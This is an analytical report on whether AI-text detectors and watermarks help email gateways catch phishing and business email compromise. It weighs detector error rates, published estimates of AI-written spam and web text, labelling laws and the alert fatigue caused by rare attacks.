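Attackers have a reason to hide AI use that most honest senders lack. Suppose they run their messages through a program that rewrites AI text, and the signal then detects only half of them, compared with 95% of harmless AI-written messages. With m at 80% and b at 20%, the ratio drops from 4 to 2.1. With b at 60%, it drops from 1.33 to 0.70. In that second case, a flagged message is less likely to be malicious than an unflagged one, even though attackers use AI more often.

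The difference can also help the gateway. Few honest senders would ask a model to copy a screenshot of a Google email, so the yellow highlighting that Wescott described could have a ratio far above 1 ÷ b. The ceiling doesn't apply because the highlighting is evidence of a particular way of preparing an attack, and most honest AI use doesn't produce it.

Some evidence suggests that t varies a good deal between texts. Visokay and colleagues found that the detectors' flags were independent on human text but correlated on AI text, with correlations between pairs of detectors ranging from 0.18 to 0.56. AI texts that one detector recognises easily tend to be easy for the other too. If attackers' messages are easier or harder to detect on average than general writing, a t measured on general writing will be wrong for them.

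### One threshold for messages of every length

The formula also treats f as a single number. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied what happens when a detector applies the same threshold to texts of different lengths. Many detectors give each token a number and average them. In a short text, one or two unusual tokens can move the average a long way, so the scores of short human texts are more spread out and more of them cross the threshold. If the average score of human writing is the same at every length, then

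f at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the operator set the threshold, z is the threshold in standard deviations above the human average at that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of 200-token human-written texts flags 5% of 100-token ones and 12% of 50-token ones.

Real detectors follow this formula only if their average score is stable. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. With those thresholds, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. A simpler detector, which scores how probable the words are under GPT-2, flagged only 1%, because its average score for human passages is lower when they are short. But it misses nearly all AI text at short lengths.

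Length can therefore produce a likelihood ratio that has nothing to do with AI. In Janga and Zhan's test, Binoculars, with its single threshold, flagged 29.4% of human passages at 10 tokens and 6.8% at 200. Suppose nobody writing to a gateway used AI, every phishing message was 10 tokens long and every harmless message was 200. At those rates, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for phishing, and the gateway's operators might conclude that attackers were using AI. The ratio would come entirely from length, which they could count directly.

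Janga and Zhan's solution is to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, using human texts in that range. This kept the average false-positive rate at 5% for texts of 10 to 200 tokens. But Binoculars, the best of their three detectors, caught 11% of AI text at 10 tokens and 59% at 200 with those thresholds. They also let the system give no verdict at lengths where the detector is too weak. When they required the detector to catch 80% of AI text, the system gave no verdict at any length they tested.

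f depends on a text's source and language as well as its length. At 50 tokens, the GPT-2 method wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages at the same threshold. In Visokay and colleagues' data, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of pages on the web's most-linked sites and 2.2% of pages on .edu sites. Language can matter even more. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh and found that one widely downloaded tool flagged 81.4% of human-written passages.

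A gateway operator can avoid most of these problems by running the signal over a sample of harmless messages and a sample of confirmed attacks from its own mail, then dividing one flag rate by the other. This requires no estimate of b, m, t or f. The ratio won't show whether the difference in rates comes from AI use, length or language, and it will go out of date as honest senders adopt AI. The confirmed attacks include only those that a filter or employee recognised, so the ratio may differ for attacks that get through.

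### If malicious and harmless messages differ in how much AI they contain

The m/b ceiling assumes that a message is either AI-written or not. A signal that measures the degree of AI use could exceed that ceiling if attackers and honest senders use AI to different degrees.

Suppose models write 10% of harmless messages from scratch and edit another 50%, and write 60% of malicious messages from scratch and edit another 20%. If both written and edited messages count as AI-written, b is 60% and m is 80%, so a perfect signal has a ratio of 1.33. If the signal flags only messages that a model wrote from scratch, the ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, which is well above the ceiling of 1.67 under the broader definition. The formula still holds, but the narrower definition of "AI-written" lowers b to 10%.

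Attackers and honest senders may not differ this much. In Columbia Engineering's account of a 2025 study of malicious email, lead author Hao says attackers mainly use AI to "improve email quality" by removing typos and grammatical errors. Many honest people do the same. About two-thirds of work-related writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, critique or summarise existing text, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 research institute. That figure counts requests rather than finished emails, so it is only a rough guide to how much correspondence people edit with AI.

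Current detectors measure the degree of AI use poorly, at least when they give their usual yes-or-no verdicts. Visokay and colleagues sorted documents by the share of the text that a model had written. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-written, while the Pangram models flagged a quarter or more of the documents that were less than a quarter AI-written. Two gateways using different detectors could therefore have quite different values of b for the same mail.

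AI editing also changes text differently from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts with about 40,000 AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts and higher entropy, meaning that they spread their words more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals, and their entropy was lower. Simple measures of style distinguished edited text from generated text far better than from human text, which is encouraging for an email gateway meant to flag generated messages and ignore polished ones.

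*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further and estimates, for every word, whether AI changed it and how much. The overall amount of AI editing, S, is the share of words that AI affected, Q, multiplied by the average size of those changes, M. Light changes to 80% of the words (M = 0.1) and heavy changes to 10% of them (M = 0.8) both give an S of 0.08, but a gateway could tell them apart by their Q and M. In tests, the average S rose from 0.085 to 0.317 as models polished the texts more heavily. Given one word that AI had edited and one that it had not, the program gave the edited word the higher score about 88% of the time.

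A gateway would still have to choose how much AI use triggers a flag. For security, the best threshold is where malicious and harmless messages differ most, which a gateway can find only by comparing samples of both. Attackers could then stay below the threshold by writing a rough draft themselves and asking a model to polish it. Lowering the threshold to catch them would again flag honest people's AI-polished mail, and probably more human-written mail as well. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, counting GPTZero's "Mixed" labels as AI use and accepting lower-confidence verdicts raised the false-flag rate on pre-ChatGPT essays about tenfold.

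## How much harmless and malicious text is AI-written

The usefulness of a flag depends on how much malicious mail and how much benign mail is AI-written. A gateway's operators can rarely observe either share, because incoming mail isn't labelled as AI-written or human-written. Published estimates of the malicious AI share, m, range from 4% to 86%. The best evidence for the benign AI share, b, comes from web pages, which researchers can collect freely, unlike other people's email.

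### Spam and business email compromise

The most careful estimate of m comes from a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, which was accepted at the Internet Measurement Conference in 2025. Columbia Engineering calls it the first academic study to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing. The study covered hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025, and it reported results separately for spam and business email compromise (BEC). According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, a BEC attack typically asks a senior person, such as a chief financial officer, for a wire transfer.

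Nobody knew for certain which of these emails were AI-written, so the researchers measured the detectors' false-positive rate on real criminal emails sent before ChatGPT's release, when any flag was almost certainly a false alarm. They also generated a varied set of AI emails to calibrate the detectors.

Three detection methods all showed attackers' use of AI rising steadily after ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails were AI-written, according to the most precise of the three.

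These figures are lower bounds. When a detector almost never flags human text, the share it flags is roughly m × t. If t were 80%, the true shares would be about 64% for spam and 17.5% for BEC. The undercount may be worse for BEC because its messages can be very short, such as one asking whether the finance chief is at her desk. Barracuda explains the gap between the two figures differently, saying that BEC is precise work aimed at one person and that AI has spread through it much more slowly than through bulk mail.

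The 51% figure is a poor stand-in for m at a gateway meant mainly to stop password theft. Much spam is unsolicited advertising, and neither headline figure measures phishing specifically. The corpus also contains only mail that Barracuda caught. Barracuda thinks the polish AI adds probably helps emails get past filters. If so, the AI-written share would be higher among the attacks that got through, which are the ones a new signal is meant to catch.

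Attackers also used AI to produce reworded versions of the same email, apparently to test which wording worked best. Because the 51% is a share of messages, each variant counts separately, and a few heavy users of AI could raise the figure a good deal even if most spammers had not changed how they write.

News coverage overstated the result. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* applied the 51% to all malicious and spam email, including BEC. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* changed it to "almost all of your junk mail".

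### Why security companies report higher figures

Alger (2024), in *AI is responsible for 40% of business email compromise (BEC) emails*, reported an estimate by the email-security company VIPRE that 40% of BEC emails in the second quarter of 2024 were AI-generated. That is almost three times the 14% that the academic study found nearly a year later. According to SC Media's *AI-generated emails make up 40% of BEC lures, security firm says*, VIPRE ran a sample of BEC emails through several public detectors, including GPTZero, Quillbot, ZeroGPT, Sapling and Scribbr. SC Media asked how many emails were in the sample but got no answer.

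False alarms could account for the whole difference. Suppose 14% of the emails were AI-written and the tools together caught 95% of those. To reach 40%, they would have to flag 31% of the human-written emails. Five independent tools would do that with a false-positive rate of only about 7% each, if VIPRE counted every email that any one of them flagged. VIPRE may have combined the verdicts more cautiously, or its customers may have received more AI-written mail. There is no way to tell without a count of how many emails from before ChatGPT the tools flag.

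The figures above 80% measure something broader than AI-written text. KnowBe4 (2025), a company that sells security training and email filtering, announced that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed "exhibited some use of AI", but did not say how it determined this. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) put the share of "AI driven" phishing attacks over the previous six months at 85.8%. The surrounding chapter covers the use of AI to research victims, generate malicious links, vary attachments and write malware. An attacker who used AI for all of these tasks but typed the email by hand could count as AI-driven, even though the text would contain no provenance signal.

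The 82.6% figure has since appeared elsewhere with a different meaning. Digital Watch's *AI-driven scams dominate malicious email campaigns* attributes it to the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency, as the share of emails with malicious links that include AI-made text, video or voice. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that the software company Kaseya cited 83% of phishing and 40% of BEC as "industry research". These are very probably the KnowBe4 and VIPRE numbers repeated, not independent measurements.

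Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, does describe its method, and its results were very different. According to *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), its analysts examined samples of phishing emails that had got past filters and that employees had then reported. They looked for surface signs of AI in the email or the page it linked to: generic templates with rounded boxes and thick coloured borders, emojis next to the instructions, polished formal language, and section labels such as "Main Content" left in the HTML. The share of emails with such signs was under 5% in the months before November 2025, 4% in November, 56% in December and 40% in January.

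A few large operations with a new template could have produced the fourteenfold rise in one month, so it is better evidence about campaigns than about criminals in general. The November sample was also smaller than the others. The signs are common in honest marketing too, and Hoxhunt doesn't report how often they occur there. Still, the swing shows how quickly m can change at a gateway. If a signal tracked these templates and harmless mail stayed the same, its likelihood ratio would also have risen about fourteenfold between November and December, then fallen by more than a quarter in January.

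| Source | Mail and date | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | Spam, April 2025 | Text flagged by the most precise of three detectors | at least 51% |
| Barracuda | BEC, April 2025 | Same | at least 14% |
| SC Media, on VIPRE | BEC, April–June 2024 | Verdicts of several public detectors | 40% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing, published March 2025 | "Some use of AI" | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing, published April 2026 | "AI driven" | 85.8% |
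| Baker and Cartier | Phishing reported by employees, November 2025 to January 2026 | Visible signs or HTML traces | 4%, 56%, 40% |

Only the first three rows estimate m in the formula, and of those, only the academic study has a published control.

### AI-written text on the web

For harmless text, the largest public measurements are of web pages. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web roughly once a month. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through Open Pangram. Of the pages from the July 2026 crawl, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them.

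Many of those pages predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot could have written them. Among pages published since its release, the share was 35%. That figure is more useful for email because nearly all the mail a gateway sees is newly written, while old web pages stay online for years. However, it covers only the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. Most are probably news articles and blog posts. Dolezal and colleagues, using a different archive, also found a share of 35% for newly published websites.

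Pew counted a page as AI-written if it scored 0.2 or more, a threshold it chose to bring the results close to those of Pangram's commercial version. The two versions gave the same verdict on 96% of the 62,370 pages Pew used to compare them. Most pages are human-written, though, and both versions can easily agree on those. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. The two versions largely agreed on how many pages were AI-written but agreed less often on which ones, so the totals are more trustworthy than the verdict on any single page.

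In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.59% of .org pages, 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages. The .gov figure is based on only 669 pages, about five of which were flagged. A gateway at a university that mostly corresponds with other universities may therefore have a much lower b than one at a retailer.

Other commercial writing can have a low b too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) tested Etsy product listings with Pangram's newest commercial detector, which flagged 0% of 2,295 listings from before ChatGPT as mostly AI-written, and less than 4% of 2,256 later ones. "Mostly AI-written" is a stricter standard than Pew's, which also included substantially edited pages, so the definitions explain some of the difference.

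### Correcting a flagged share for detector errors

All of Pew's percentages are shares of flagged pages. A detector adds some human pages to the count and leaves out some AI ones, and the two errors need not cancel. Putting the flagged share into the formula for the benign flag rate and solving for b, here the true share, gives

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (t − f)

Pew's own data supply f. In 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have written much of the web, the detector flagged about 1.07% of .com pages, and those flags were presumably nearly all mistakes. Suppose that t is 95%. The true share for .com in 2026 is then

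(9.35 − 1.07) ÷ (95 − 1.07) = 8.28 ÷ 93.93 ≈ 8.8%

In this case the correction is small. False flags added about one percentage point to the count and misses removed about 0.4.

The result depends on t, the detector's assumed sensitivity. If t is 72%, the share of AI text that Open Pangram caught on a benchmark, the .com share becomes 11.7%. When a detector seldom flags human text, the estimate is almost inversely proportional to t, so halving t roughly doubles it.

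Where AI text is rare, f matters far more. In the second half of 2023, the detector flagged 0.28% of .edu pages, less than the 0.52% it had flagged before ChatGPT. The formula then gives a true share of about −0.3%, which is impossible. The detector flagged only two .edu pages in that half-year, too few to estimate the share.

The correction fails when t and f are nearly equal, because the detector then flags about the same percentage of text whatever the true AI share is. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of three ready-made detectors on sentences from mixtures with known AI shares. Whatever the share, RADAR labeled almost everything AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT only a small portion. A third detector's estimates rose with the true share but were still far off. The text came from academic papers, and the detectors had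 probably been trained on general web text. A detector that works well on web pages could fail on invoices in the same way.

### Two studies of the same archive, far apart

Visokay and colleagues also used Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that about 24% of pages across all languages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Their estimate for English pages is 32.8%, compared with the 10% that Pew's detector flagged a month earlier.

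| Site type | Pew, flagged 2021–22 | Pew, flagged 2026 | Corrected, t = 95% | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.07% | 9.35% | 8.8% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.81% | 4.59% | 4.0% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.52% | 1.03% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.31% | 0.76% | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Some of the gap comes from settings. Visokay and colleagues chose a threshold that, based on benchmark texts, should have flagged 1% of human text. It flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. Pew's stricter setting flagged about 1%, so it would miss more lightly edited pages. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. In Pew's data, a page with a short AI-written description among human-written menus could look human.

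Visokay and colleagues then corrected for errors with a statistical model that lets f vary with language, length and type of site, and they criticise Pew for reporting raw flagged shares. But the simple correction closes little of the gap between the two studies. To match their estimate that .com is 29.5% AI-written, Pew's setting would have to catch only 29% of AI-written pages, and to match their .edu estimate, only 9%. No single value of t reconciles the two studies, so at least one of them must be mismeasuring some kinds of page. Their .com and .edu estimates also cover all languages, and AI use is higher in English, so the gap would probably be wider in a comparison restricted to English.

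Pew's figure is best taken as a lower bound, because it uses a strict threshold and isn't corrected for AI text the detector missed. The higher estimate relies on benchmarks made up largely of text from 2023 language models. If the detector catches newer models' text more often than the benchmark text, the statistical model overcorrects for misses. The statistical model also ignores the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which lowers the estimate.

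Both studies rank site types in the same order by their share of AI text, and both find that share rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it has grown by 10.8 percentage points a year on English-only pages since January 2025. They also found AI text most common on the least-linked sites, at 27.5%, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected ones. The least-linked group includes a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor, and most companies get a lot of mail from businesses like these.

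### Ordinary business email

No published study seems to measure how much harmless business email is AI-written while also reporting its error rates and describing its sample. The closest is *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024) by the email-security company Mimecast, which later updated it. Mimecast trained its own detector on about 70,000 human-written emails from its data and 17,000 emails it had generated with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then sampled 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025. The detector classified at most 10% of them as AI-written in any month.

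That sample mixed harmless and malicious mail. Mimecast shows the two separately only in a chart and gives no false-positive rate in the text, so the correction for detector errors can't be applied with any confidence. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of human-written emails and caught 95% of AI-written ones, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of 7.6%. If it wrongly flagged 8%, the true share would be 2.3%. Mimecast also lists the same numbers of emails for testing as for training, so it is unclear whether the detector was tested on any emails outside its training set.

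Surveys measure how many people use AI, not how many messages they write with it. In Exclaimer's *AI is creating a trust gap in American business email*, 65% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May and June 2026 said they used AI in some part of their communications. The most common purpose was grammar and spelling, at 20%, and 19% used it to sound more professional. If everyone sent the same amount of email and those who use AI did so for one email in ten, b would be 6.5%. If they did so for one in two, b would be 32.5%. The survey can't distinguish between those cases, and it covered communication in general, not just email.

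According to TechRadar's *'Email is at an inflection point'*, the web-hosting company Hostinger found that people wrote only 13% of global email traffic and automated systems generated the other 87%. Those systems send receipts, password resets and newsletters, and a person may have written the template years ago, so the figure doesn't measure how much email language models write. But if most mail comes from templates, a few large senders could quickly raise b by several points by asking a model to rewrite theirs.

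An organisation that still has mail from before November 2022 can, like the Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda researchers, run a detector over a sample of it, take the flag rate as f, and compare f with this month's flag rate. The difference, divided by t − f, estimates b for the organisation's own correspondents. This assumes that people still write as they did then, and that the old mail has the same mix of receipts, newsletters and personal letters as the new. A new template that the detector wrongly flags could also be mistaken for a rise in AI use, and Visokay and colleagues found that wrong flags clustered within sites.

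### Putting the two shares together

Suppose a third of harmless mail is AI-written, about the same share as among recent dated pages in Pew's study. With a perfect signal, the likelihood ratio m ÷ b would be 51 ÷ 33.3, or about 1.5, for spam and 14 ÷ 33.3, or about 0.4, for BEC. A flag would make spam slightly more likely and BEC less than half as likely as before.

This is only an illustration. The shares for malicious text come from email in April 2025 and the share for harmless text comes from web pages in July 2026, and both have changed since. If attackers now use AI for a third of their BEC emails, that ratio is already back to 1. The table shows how much the answer depends on b, using the least unreliable estimates of m.

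| Estimate of m | b = 4% (Etsy listings) | b = 10% (Mimecast's highest month) | b = 33% (recent web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 51% | 13 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| BEC, 14% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| BEC, VIPRE's 40% | 10 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The middle column is the closest match in time and medium, since Mimecast's series ends in March 2025, a month before the academic estimates. By those numbers, a flag helped somewhat in detecting spam in early 2025 but very little in detecting BEC. The right-hand column may be nearer to the present, at least for companies that get most of their email from other companies. A real detector's ratio lies between m ÷ b and 1, so the actual values in every cell would be less extreme.

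Filters already catch most spam by other means, so even a ratio of 5 in the spam row may give a gateway no new information. A screen for targeted fraud has to rely on the BEC rows, where the published shares differ by a factor of three and the ratio can be above or below 1.

Figures above 80% for phishing don't belong in this table. KnowBe4's 85.8% includes uses of AI that leave no trace in the message. Dividing it by 33% gives 2.6, but the two percentages aren't comparable unless the same broad definition is applied to honest senders, who also use AI to research customers, sort contacts and personalise mailings.

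### Marking laws and selection

The estimates above cover AI-written text, but a watermark or metadata check finds only the portion that the model's provider marked. The law increasingly determines which text providers mark.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require marking when AI assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's text or its meaning. A spelling correction therefore needs no mark, and the most common use in Exclaimer's survey may go unmarked by design. The Act also requires those who use AI to disclose it when they publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. That rule does not cover ordinary business email.

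China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to attach a visible label to AI-generated content in many situations, such as a notice at the beginning or end of a text, and to put a hidden label in the metadata of files. They encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. A provider can supply text without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a record for at least six months. Copying a paragraph from a chatbot into an email does not copy any file metadata, so a gateway would rarely see either kind of label in the body of a message.

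Both sets of rules apply to companies that offer AI services, and honest senders mostly use those companies' products without modifying them. Attackers can choose tools that add no mark, which lowers both t for malicious messages and the likelihood ratio.

For instance, suppose a third of harmless mail is AI-written and 60% of that carries a detectable mark, while only 20% of AI-written malicious mail does. The ratios from the illustration would fall by two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5 for spam and from 0.4 to 0.14 for BEC, so a mark would be fairly reassuring. The absence of a mark would raise the odds of spam by only about 12% and of BEC by about 21%, because most harmless mail would have no mark either.

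OpenAI's default marking covers ChatGPT in the EU but not the API, so some honest senders' messages are more likely to carry a mark than others. A sales assistant in Lyon who drafts a quotation in ChatGPT may send a marked email, while a colleague in Chicago who does the same sends an unmarked one. A company whose bulk-mail software calls the API may send thousands of unmarked messages a day. A gateway that treated marks as a warning would mostly flag European correspondents who use chatbots directly.

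The 60% and 20% are invented, because nobody has published what share of harmless or malicious email carries a watermark. Measuring this would require providers to run their private tests on large samples of both kinds of email. Until someone does, the shares in the earlier tables can't be used as watermark shares, even if the detectors behind them were perfect.

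## Rare attacks and the number of false alarms

The two AI shares determine how much a flag changes the odds that a message is malicious. The odds after a flag also depend on the odds before it, and attacks are very rare in most inboxes. Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, when they were building *intrusion detection systems*, programs that monitor computers and networks and raise an alarm when something looks like a break-in.

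### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records make one event, the site has about 100,000 events a day, and two of them are attacks.

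| Attacks detected | Harmless events that raise an alarm | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Only two attacks happen each day, so at most two alarms can be real, while each of the 99,998 harmless events can set off a false one. Missing 30% of the attacks therefore lowers precision by only eight percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit what such a system can do, and that the site would need a rate of about one in 100,000. He advised designers to compare the number of false alarms with the number of attacks they expect to catch, not with the number of harmless events.

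He wanted at least half of all alarms to be real, and thought even that standard was lenient. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most people would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had yet run such an experiment with security staff.

A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real systems. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to one in 100,000, but he suspected that the harmless traffic in the tests was too uniform to trigger many false alarms.

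He acknowledged that his traffic figures were assumptions, but his argument holds for other figures because the tolerable false-alarm rate rises and falls with the prevalence of attacks. He also pointed out that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however bad the detector. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, a gateway that never flags anything correctly classifies 99.99% of its mail.

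### How rare attacks are in delivered mail

The share of messages that are attacks depends on where in the mail system a screen is placed. Cloudflare (2025), which sells email filtering, found that more than 5% of the messages it analysed were malicious. That figure presumably covers incoming mail before any filtering. A new screen usually works on mail that the existing filter has let through, where attacks are far rarer.

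Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, counted phishing in mail that had already reached employees' accounts at thousands of organisations. In three months of 2020 and 2021 they found about 808,000 phishing emails and 4.3 billion others, or about one in 5,300. The monthly figures ranged from about one in 3,300 to one in 9,200. The labels came from Barracuda's classifiers, which looked only for phishing that contained a link, so the true number was higher. But the count included the spam folder, so phishing was probably rarer in the main inbox.

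Business email compromise is rarer. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues found less than one such attack per 50,000 emails that had passed a spam filter (*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, 2019).

More recent vendor data suggest a lower prevalence still. According to Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* (2026), which covers 696 customer assessments, the median organisation behind Microsoft's filter received 408 "advanced threats" per 1,000 users a year. Microsoft's *Breaking down the infinite workday* puts the average worker's mail at 117 messages a day, or about 29,000 in a year of 250 working days, which implies about one threat in 72,000 messages. Proofpoint classed only 5.4% of the threats as business email compromise, or about one message in 1.3 million. Proofpoint, which sells a competitor to Microsoft's product, counted only threats that its own product recognised,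 so the true prevalence could be higher.

The share of delivered messages that are malicious therefore realistically ranges from about one in a few thousand to one in a million. The table shows results for two screens across that range and at two higher values. The content detector looks for evidence of an attack, such as a suspicious link, and flags 76% of malicious messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. The provenance screen comes from the earlier example, where attackers use AI for 80% of their messages and honest senders for 60%. It also flags 76% of malicious messages, but it flags 57% of harmless ones.

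| Share of mail that is malicious | Content detector: precision | Content detector: false alarms per attack caught | Provenance screen: precision | Provenance screen: false alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88% | 0.13 | 1.3% | 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 1.3 | 0.13% | 750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 13 | 0.013% | 7,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 1,300 | 0.00013% | 750,000 |

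Precision falls slowly with prevalence while most flags are correct. Once false alarms dominate, it falls roughly in proportion to prevalence, so a tenfold drop in attacks cuts precision about tenfold. False alarms dominate the provenance screen's flags in every row.

Cidon and colleagues measured the same effect on real mail. One classifier in their system looks only for emails that use an employee's name with an unfamiliar address. In a test on mail from several hundred organisations, it caught every known attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless email in 6,300. Its precision was still 11.7%, because attacks were several times rarer than false alarms. Requiring a second classifier to also find the text or link suspicious raised precision to 98.2%.

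### From precision to working hours

An organisation whose 10,000 employees each receive 117 emails a day handles 1.17 million messages daily. If one in 10,000 is malicious, 117 of those messages are attacks. We assume an analyst needs five minutes to check a message's sender, link and any earlier correspondence.

| Per day | Content detector | Provenance screen |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 89 | 89 |
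| Harmless messages flagged | 1,170 | 667,000 |
| Time to review all flags | 105 hours | 55,600 hours |
| Analysts needed, at 8 hours each | 13 | 6,950 |

Thirteen analysts are expensive, but a large company could hire them or tighten the threshold. The provenance screen would need almost 7,000 analysts to protect 10,000 people, and they would find no more attacks than the 13 would.

An analyst would find nearly seven attacks a day by reviewing the content detector's flags, but only one every 78 working days by reviewing the provenance screen's flags. Opening messages at random would find one every 104 working days, so the provenance screen saves little effort compared with having no screen.

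### What reviewers do when most alarms are false

Security teams already work with alerts of very low precision. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, dating from 2018 to 2022. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all alerts belonged to successful attacks. On the quietest days, each of the team's nine members would have had to judge about 2,700 alerts, or one every eleven seconds of an eight-hour shift. Since 2020 the centre has handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the address concerned.

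The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The alerts recorded traces of seven of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Despite the large number of alarms, the other four attacks left no trace in the network alerts.

Of the alerts, 49% were what security staff call *benign triggers*, meaning that the rule correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation had decided to keep for an old system. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic also found that practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A correct AI flag on an honest supplier's email is a benign trigger too. A team can write an exception for one old computer, but an exception for everyone who legitimately writes with AI would cover more than half of the mail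 in this example.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes how analysts cope with too many alarms. Analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alarm, skim the queue for the highest severity ratings, and trust the tool's own rating too much. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Yang and colleagues recall the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team did not act on alerts that fired beforehand.

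Layman and Roden, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), tested how the false alarm rate affects reviewers. They recruited 52 volunteers from computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office at a university in North Carolina. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", where one user logs in from two distant cities within a few hours. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The volunteers did not know how reliable the system was and received no feedback during the main task.

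| Median result, unless stated | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

Most of the drop in precision follows from Bayes' rule rather than from worse judgement. Someone who escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when there are 25 of each, but 39% when there are seven real alarms and 43 false ones. Layman and Roden suggest instead that people who saw more real attacks learned to recognise false alarms better, but the two groups made about the same share of correct decisions.

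Layman and Roden offer two possible reasons for the extra time. People may check more carefully when they distrust a system, and participants who saw few real attacks may have taken longer to learn what one looks like. Even at 21.4 seconds per flag, the provenance screen would occupy about 500 full-time reviewers.

In Layman and Roden's experiment, participants did not miss significantly more attacks when 86% of alarms were false, but the session lasted only an hour. Layman and Roden contrast this result with Sawyer and Hancock's experiment on malicious emails, in which people became worse at spotting attacks as attacks grew rarer. The decline appeared when only 1% of the emails were malicious. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, the share of attacks among the provenance screen's flags would be about 75 times smaller than 1%.

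Layman and Roden review earlier laboratory studies, which found that people act on alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are right. When people have no information to help confirm the alarms, they tend to act on all of them or none. An AI flag is this kind of alarm, because knowing that a model wrote an invoice doesn't help a reviewer check whether the bank details are genuine.

### The false-alarm rate a screen would need

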